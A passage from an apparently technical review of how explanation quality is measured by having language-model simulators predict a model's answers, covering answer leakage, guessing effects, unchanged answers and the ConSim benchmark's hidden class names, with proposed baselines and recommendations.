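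The researchers take the difference as evidence that models know something about their own decisions that outsiders do not. The difference is about one point of raw accuracy, and explanations borrowed from other models produced roughly 90% of the gain. This may be because different models often decide for the same reasons, which would make a borrowed explanation accurate. Or it may be that any sensible discussion of a case helps a simulator with similar ones.

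One example shows how a model's own reasons can help simulators predict its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had been there for less than two years, and Claude that her pay was low for her age and education. When the profile was changed to give her more years in the job and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 switched to no, while Claude still answered yes. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly when given that model's explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's. Neither explanation mentions the changed profile, and both support the same original answer, so the simulators must have used the reasons in the explanations.

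Explanations can also mislead. Mayne and colleagues counted the cases in which all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation. Across the ten models they list, the share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. These figures overstate how often the explanation caused the error, because they include cases the simulators would have got wrong anyway. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men in the car die instead of swerving into four women, and explained that a car should not swerve into pedestrians. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

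### Explanations of unusual behavior

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less favorable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They searched a model's responses to real user prompts for unexpected behavior, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led it to treat "max" as the upper limit, which it was not.

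The simulator reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then predicts whether the edit would change the behavior. An edit counts as changing the behavior if it made the behavior at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. The conversation includes the model's original response, so the simulator sees that response whether or not it is also given an explanation.

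Karvonen and colleagues used five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and two task models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. The task models' ordinary explanations did not help the simulators. The researchers then trained both task models on explanations from earlier investigations. The new explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, so relying on these predictions reduced their accuracy more.

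Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference from Mayne's positive result. A patient record lists about ten features, and an explanation only has to identify which ones matter, whereas in an open-ended conversation the cause could be any phrase in the prompt. The investigators also selected behavior that seemed surprising, which is probably harder to explain than a typical answer. An NSG of 30% on tables of records is therefore weak evidence that explanations would help elsewhere.

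They also tested three tools that describe a model's internal activations. None improved a simulator's predictions, even though the tools' descriptions almost always covered both the detail that the edit changed and the behavior itself. Only one tool was checked for whether its descriptions explicitly connected the two, and they did so for just 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

Hase and Potts's training method shows a similar gap between tasks. Karvonen and colleagues report that it gained 35 points on questions with a planted hint but only 2 points on general benchmark questions. A planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option B, gives the model one obvious cause to report.

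Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 why another model had agreed with a user who stated an opinion about a personal dispute. Opus blamed the user's opinion every time, whether or not removing it would have changed the answer. The test had equal numbers of both kinds of case, so Opus scored at chance. If the test had contained only answers that depended on the opinion, the same explanation would have scored 100%.

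### When explanations mainly encourage guessing

Some reported gains depend on how a test scores a simulator that declines to answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* changed yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA in seven ways, such as replacing a key term or adding a condition. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, acted as simulators. They could decline to guess, but this counted as a wrong prediction.

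The average gain from explanations was about 30 points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger one. The following results are for GPT-4's chains of thought on changed questions that GPT-4 also wrote:

| Simulator | Share of questions guessed | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on guessed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, without explanation | 56.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, with explanation | 91.4% | 80.7% | 88.2% |
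| GPT-4.1, without explanation | 76.8% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1, with explanation | 91.9% | 80.9% | 88.1% |

The weaker simulator gained 33 points overall but only about 4 on the questions it chose to guess, so most of the improvement came from guessing more often. This could still reflect real help, since the additional guesses were mostly right. But random guesses on yes-or-no questions are right half the time, so a simulator that guesses more often will score higher even if it has learned nothing. Requiring an answer to every question, as in Hase and Bansal's tests, would have avoided this problem.

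The study also included 28 people, who had to answer every time. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. But the explanations made them much more confident in their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

### When the model's answer stays the same

A small change to an input often leaves the answer unchanged. In the StrategyQA study, the models' answers changed for 35% to 53% of the questions, depending on the type of edit. A simulator that always repeated the original answer would therefore be right 47% to 65% of the time. The baseline condition allows for this because the simulator sees the original answer there too, but the simulator may not make good use of it.

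The simulators in the study by Mayne and colleagues predicted too many changes. One simulator, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, the rate fell to 18.2%. If answers stayed the same in two-thirds of all pairs, this drop alone would add about 11.5 percentage points to accuracy, more than the simulator's entire gain of 10.9.

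An explanation could have this effect in two ways. If it identifies short tenure as the deciding factor, the simulator can infer that changing the education level will not change the answer, which is useful information about the model. But a long, forceful defense of the original answer might also make the simulator less likely to predict any change, whichever feature is different. The explanation would then get credit for repeating the answer more persuasively, and this should count as leakage even though the simulator could already see the answer.

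An explanation that gives a good reason should help the simulator recognize which changes matter, while one that only repeats the answer pushes every prediction towards the original answer. Experimenters can distinguish these effects by reporting accuracy separately for changed and unchanged answers, or by using equal numbers of each, as Hase and Bansal roughly did. Mayne and colleagues balanced the gold labels of their records, but the model's own answers may still be unbalanced. Another useful control would be an explanation of similar length that restates the answer without giving a reason. The borrowed explanations cannot serve as this control because they contain reasons of their own.

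Explanations sometimes make simulators less likely to repeat the original answer. In the StrategyQA study, GPT-4's explanations reduced how often the stronger simulator did so for all seven types of edit, by 1.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

### When the explanation covers the changed case

An explanation of one answer can contain the answer to another question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a follow-up to their StrategyQA study, Hong and Roth (2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, had to predict a task model's exact answer to the second question from that model's explanation of its first answer. The three task models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

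Chains of thought raised the share of exact matches by 18.4 to 24.0 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by 2.8 to 4.5. In one example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the chain of thought, the passage does not mention that office. This almost reveals the model's output, which was that the question had no answer.

An explanation ought to convey some of this. If a model treats the passage as never mentioning the office, that will affect its answers to several questions. But it is also true that the passage never mentions the office, and any careful reader would agree. When Hong and Roth gave the simulator Llama 3's chains of thought to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 points for predicting Llama 3's own answers. Most of the benefit apparently came from help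 with understanding the passage, which lets a simulator work out the answer itself, rather than from information about a particular model.

Hong and Roth also ran a version of Pruthi and colleagues' test, with explanations shown only in training. Chains of thought were the only type of explanation that consistently helped, and Hong and Roth argue that answer leakage alone can hardly account for this. But the simulator may have become better at reading passages in general rather than at imitating the task model.

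An explanation can reveal the answer more directly by listing what the model would do in other cases. The training examples that Karvonen and colleagues used contain such lists. The one for randomNum includes the finding that Gemma describes the range correctly about 97% of the time when the parameters have neutral names like "a" and "b". If the test includes this edit, the simulator can read the result from the explanation.

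Whether this is leakage depends on the explainer's access to the test. The trained models wrote their explanations without seeing the edits that the simulator would face. A correct prediction would therefore have shown that a model could predict some of its own behavior, and it would have been useful to a reader. But a model given the test questions in advance could answer them all and list the answers in its explanation, which would be a longer version of the trivial explanation.

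The method of Chen and colleagues is vulnerable to leakage because it derives the test questions from the explanation. If a model explains why eagles can fly and adds that it would also answer yes for sparrows and robins, the question writer may well ask about them. The records in Mayne's test do not depend on the explanation, so an explanation that listed the model's answers would have to cover every possible change. The heart disease records have 13 features. If each had three possible values, 338 records would differ from a given one in one or two features. A short explanation can't list the answers for all of them, and to let a reader predict most of those answers, it has to state something like a rule.

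### When the explanation reveals confidence

A written explanation can show how close the model came to giving a different answer, as can a highlight whose position encodes confidence. The baseline does not show this. One explanation in the cancer data describes the patient's risk as moderate and recurrence as still less likely than not. A simulator can infer that the answer might change if the case were slightly worse.

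Information about how easily a model would change its answer should not count as leakage, because it is a fact about the decision that someone relying on the model would want to know. But it is not a reason for the answer, and "yes, but only just" would convey it equally well. A test of the value of the reasons should therefore show the model's confidence both with and without the explanation, just as it shows the original answer.

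Mayne and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence but did not include the ratings in the simulator prompts they published. Explanations raised the score by 11.9 points for high-confidence answers, 10.2 for medium and 4.5 for low, although only 2% of predictions involved low-confidence answers. These figures cannot show how much of the gain came from confidence. Explanations of confident answers may contain clearer reasons. They may also sound more certain, which would make the simulators less likely to predict a change and so correct their most common mistake.

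## ConSim: language-model simulators and hidden class names

Like Hase and Bansal's human study, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) guards against leakage by explaining some items and testing the simulator on others. The simulator is a language model that reads the explained examples in its prompt and needs no further training. To stop it from simply doing the task itself, *ConSim* also includes versions in which codes such as "Class_0" replace the class names. These codes make a new kind of leakage possible, because an explanation can reveal what a code stands for.

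### How the test works

ConSim evaluates concept-based explanations, which describe a model's decisions through recurring patterns in its internal activity, called concepts. In one experiment, the task model classifies short biographies into ten professions. An algorithm splits the model's activity just before the output into concepts, and the five words that activate a concept most strongly serve as its description. One concept has the words "surgeon", "neurosurgery", "surgery", "surgeons" and "surgical". The explanation lists the concepts that count for or against each profession and can also list those that contributed to a single prediction.

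A full prompt has three parts:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task, the names of the classes and the main concepts for each class.
2. It reads 20 examples with their predicted labels, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the task model's output for 20 new items.

The new items come with no explanation, "as it would leak the label". The task model is wrong on half of the 40 items, as in Hase and Bansal's study. The score is simulation accuracy, and the control is the same prompt without explanations.

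Language models make such tests very cheap. More than 23,000 experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about $7. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), one of the algorithms for finding concepts, ranked first with GPT-4o-mini and with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a free software library that includes ConSim as a measure of an explanation's general usefulness, so others can now run the test easily.

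In 2025 there was fairly little evidence that language models could replace people in simulation tests. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had used seven language models to repeat one human study of explanations, and reproduced most of its conclusions. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that human simulators would rank the methods in the same order as language models do.

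An earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS* (2023), also used a language model, GPT-4, as the simulator and gave no explanations for the test items. Mills, Su and colleagues wrote that this "immunizes" the evaluation against label leakage. They used yes-or-no questions without an objective answer, such as moral dilemmas, because on objective questions an explanation that only taught the subject, such as calculus, could help GPT-4 predict a model's correct answers without containing any information about that model. ConSim instead uses ordinary classification datasets, where a capable language model can often work out the correct answer. Averaged over all topics, none of the explanation methods tested in *ALMANACS* beat the control without explanations.

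### When the simulator can see the class names

In the original experiments, explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini when the prompt contained the real class names. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication with four other simulators and six datasets. They added two types of explanation, highlighted words and free-text rationales. For the datasets with many classes, they used groups of three classes that the task model often confuses, such as dentist, physician and surgeon.

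With visible names, the best concept method typically raised accuracy by one to three points for three of the simulators. Accuracy was already high without any information about the task model. A prompt with only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Let a be the share of the task model's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and b the share of its errors. Since half of the items are errors,

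accuracy = ½ · a + ½ · b.

A simulator that always gives the gold label has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 0.5. A simulator that scores 0.7 must have a + b = 1.4. Since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 0.4, so the simulator gives the same wrong answer as the task model on at least 40% of the task model's errors, even though it has seen none of the model's outputs.

This is probably because the same items mislead both models. If a surgeon's biography mentions only hospital posts and insurance plans, both may answer "physician". Balancing the items by correctness lowers the score of a simulator that always gives the gold label, but a simulator still gets credit for matching mistakes that any similar model would make.

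On IMDB's movie reviews, each of the four simulators matched the gold label more than 90% of the time with only the task description and class names. They matched the task model's predictions on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, whichever explanations they had. The explanations evidently did not teach them where the task model makes mistakes.

Very different explanations could also earn the same score. Two methods averaged 0.712. For the group with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" had the words "Scholarship", "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the class, while the other's had "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in its favor.

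Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mainly solve the classification task and adjust their answers only slightly in response to explanations. They present this as a hypothesis, since the explanations may have contained little useful information. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when it disagreed with that output, generally lowered the scores.

### What the simulator lacks when the names are hidden

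When class names are hidden, the simulator has to predict which profession the task model would choose and also work out which code stands for that profession. A simulator that recognizes a surgeon's biography still can't answer without the information that "Class_0" means "surgeon". The results with visible names show that it can often predict the profession from general knowledge. An explanation that reveals what the codes mean can raise the score a great deal.

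Suppose there are three classes and the simulator would score 66% if it could see their names. When codes replace the names and the simulator has no examples or explanations, it can only guess, so it scores about 33%. An explanation that matches every code to its name should bring the score back to about 66%. That is a gain of about 33 points from an explanation that gives no information about how the task model decides.

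The examples also give some evidence about what the codes mean, but it is noisy because half of the predicted labels are wrong. With three classes and 20 examples, each code appears about seven times. If the errors are evenly spread, three or four of the biographies labeled "Class_0" describe surgeons and the rest describe dentists or physicians. With two classes, each code is attached to roughly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the examples give no evidence about the codes. The high share of errors was meant to make the simulator learn about the task model, but it also makes the codes harder to decipher without help.

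This help may matter most for small language models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that replacing meaningful labels with unrelated words such as "Foo" and "Bar" reduced accuracy more for small models than for large ones, and that large models benefited more from additional examples. A stronger simulator might therefore infer more of the codes by itself and gain less from an explanation that reveals them.

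### An explanation that only names the class

To test whether revealing the codes is enough, Poché and colleagues introduced a trivial explanation called classes-as-concepts, in which each class has exactly one concept, described by the class's name. When class names are visible, the explanation is redundant because it links the concept "surgeon" to the class "surgeon" as supporting evidence. When they are hidden, it links "surgeon" to "Class_0" in the same way. The explanation doesn't include any word or fact that led the task model to its decision.

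They compared it with six other concept methods, using Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator. The best of the six was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the task model's activity with only a few active concepts at a time. The gains over prompts without explanations, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Explanation | Visible names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Classes-as-concepts | 0.2 | 13.8 |
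| Sparse autoencoder | about 2 at most | about 11.6 |

The trivial explanation had no significant effect when the class names were visible, but it beat all six methods by statistically significant margins when they were hidden. The task model, the test items and the wording of the concepts were the same both times. If the explanation had contained information about how the task model decides, some of its benefit should have remained when the names were visible. The gain of 13.8 points must therefore come almost entirely from revealing the codes.

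The trivial explanation beat the sparse autoencoder by only 2.2 points, and the comparison used one simulator, so the order could change with another. The trivial explanation would expose the problem even without ranking first, because in a sound test it should score about the same as no explanation.

### How ordinary explanations reveal the codes

The sparse autoencoder's results suggest that ordinary explanations benefit in the same way. Its gain was about 11.6 points with hidden names but at most about 2 with visible ones. Most of the larger gain probably comes from helping the simulator decipher the codes. Some of it may come from real information about the task model that doesn't help when the simulator can solve the task directly, but these experiments cannot show how much.

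The example prompt that Poché and colleagues published in 2025 shows how easily concept words can reveal hidden class names. The prompt uses visible names and concepts from NMF. For nine of the ten professions, the words for the most important concepts include the profession itself, such as "attorney", "nurse" or "photographer". The exception is "physician", but one of its concepts includes "medicine", "healthcare" and "doctors". Hiding the class names would replace "physician" with a code but leave these words in place, and a language model would easily infer the profession from "doctors".

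Poché and colleagues point out that removing the class names from the explanations would therefore not be enough, because a synonym or any other telling description also reveals the class. Removing every telling word would ruin many good explanations. If the task model recognizes surgeons by words such as "neurosurgery", an accurate explanation has to mention them, and this reveals which profession the code stands for. RORA has the same problem with words like "not", which can both reveal a label and give the reason for it.

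This also casts doubt on the original ranking of concept methods. In 2025, the methods scored about the same as prompts without explanations when the class names were visible, and some scored clearly higher only when the names were hidden. NMF may have ranked first because its concepts describe the task model best, or because its word lists are the easiest to match with the classes. Singular value decomposition (SVD) came last, and its word lists may both describe the model poorly and be hard to match with the classes. In the replication, SVD's concept for "dentist" included "Scholarship" and "Professor", which would give a simulator little help in working out what the code means.

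### Why separate test items do not stop this leak

A code keeps the same meaning throughout the test, so once one explanation has connected "Class_0" with "surgeon", the simulator can use that knowledge for every later biography. The label of one explained item, by contrast, is irrelevant to the next item.

Pruthi and colleagues planted a position code in highlighted words, but it carried only labels that their simulators already had. In ConSim's hidden-name version, the simulator has the labels but not their meanings, so even an explanation that merely translates a label gives it new information. Withholding explanations of the test items therefore protects a test only if the explanations of other items cannot reveal anything else that the test hides.

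This qualifies the claim by Mills and colleagues that the separation makes a test immune to leakage. Their own benchmark avoids this particular leak through its choice of labels as well as the separation, because GPT-4 can already interpret "yes" and "no".

One remedy would be to tell the simulator what the codes mean both with and without the explanation, just as counterfactual tests show the original answer in both conditions. But this would reveal the class names and let the simulator solve the task directly, which ConSim hides the names to prevent. Neither version of the test measures only what an explanation conveys about the task model.

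Another remedy is to use classes-as-concepts as the baseline instead of no explanation, much as REV compares a rationale with a restatement of the answer. Against this baseline, none of the six concept methods would have a positive score, and the sparse autoencoder would score −2.2. Such a score would mean only that the test provides no evidence of a benefit beyond the leak. The autoencoder's concepts could still be useful, because they might convey something about the task model while revealing the codes less clearly.

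### Recommendations for future tests

Poché and colleagues recommend including classes-as-concepts or a similar trivial explanation whenever a test hides the class names. This takes little effort and makes the leak visible, but it does not correct the other methods' scores.

They also recommend using a larger share of task-model errors. If three-quarters of the items were errors, a simulator that always gave the gold label would score only 25%, so it would gain less from deciphering the codes and then solving the task. But the simulator would still get credit for mistakes it shares with the task model, and the test would be less representative of the model's usual behavior.

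Poché and colleagues also recommend using several simulators, favoring the more capable ones and reporting their results separately. In the replication, explanations lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four simulators, which an average would have hidden. However, agreement between simulators is weak evidence that a test works. The other three gave the same answer about 85% of the time, but they may all have been solving the task in the same way. Poché and colleagues also advise repeating the test on enough samples and reporting how large each effect is, because a statistically significant gain can still be tiny.

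Finally, they recommend new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot solve from what it already knows. In the replication, explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the labels include "anger", "annoyance" and "neutral" and the simulators did worse without help. But explanations brought no overall gain in ALMANACS, so a difficult task does not guarantee that they will help.

### What stronger simulators might change

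The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Poché and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to larger or better models. A stronger simulator might make better use of an explanation, but it might also work out the codes from the examples alone, so revealing what they mean would help less.

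Stronger models are unlikely to solve the problem with visible class names, because they are also better at the task itself. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) used 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in place of the participants in five human studies. One task was to identify professions from biographies. The models did so well without explanations that there was little room for explanations to improve their accuracy, and Kenny and colleagues therefore advise extra caution with text classification. They scored answers against the gold labels, so their result doesn't show how well the models would predict another model's mistakes.

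In another part of their study, Kenny and colleagues created a task with no real-world meaning. The inputs are five numbers with names such as X1 and X2, and a made-up formula determines whether the outcome is 0 or 1. A model can't solve this from general knowledge, and an explanation has no familiar class names to reveal. Eight of the 14 models ranked the two types of explanation and the control in the same order as people had in a comparable study.

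Even this design does not isolate the value of an explanation. The control prompt contained five labelled examples. The counterfactual explanations, which came first in the human ranking, added a changed version of each example with the opposite outcome. This doubled the number of labelled examples, so a model could have done better because it had more data. A fairer control would have included five extra labelled examples without presenting them as explanations.
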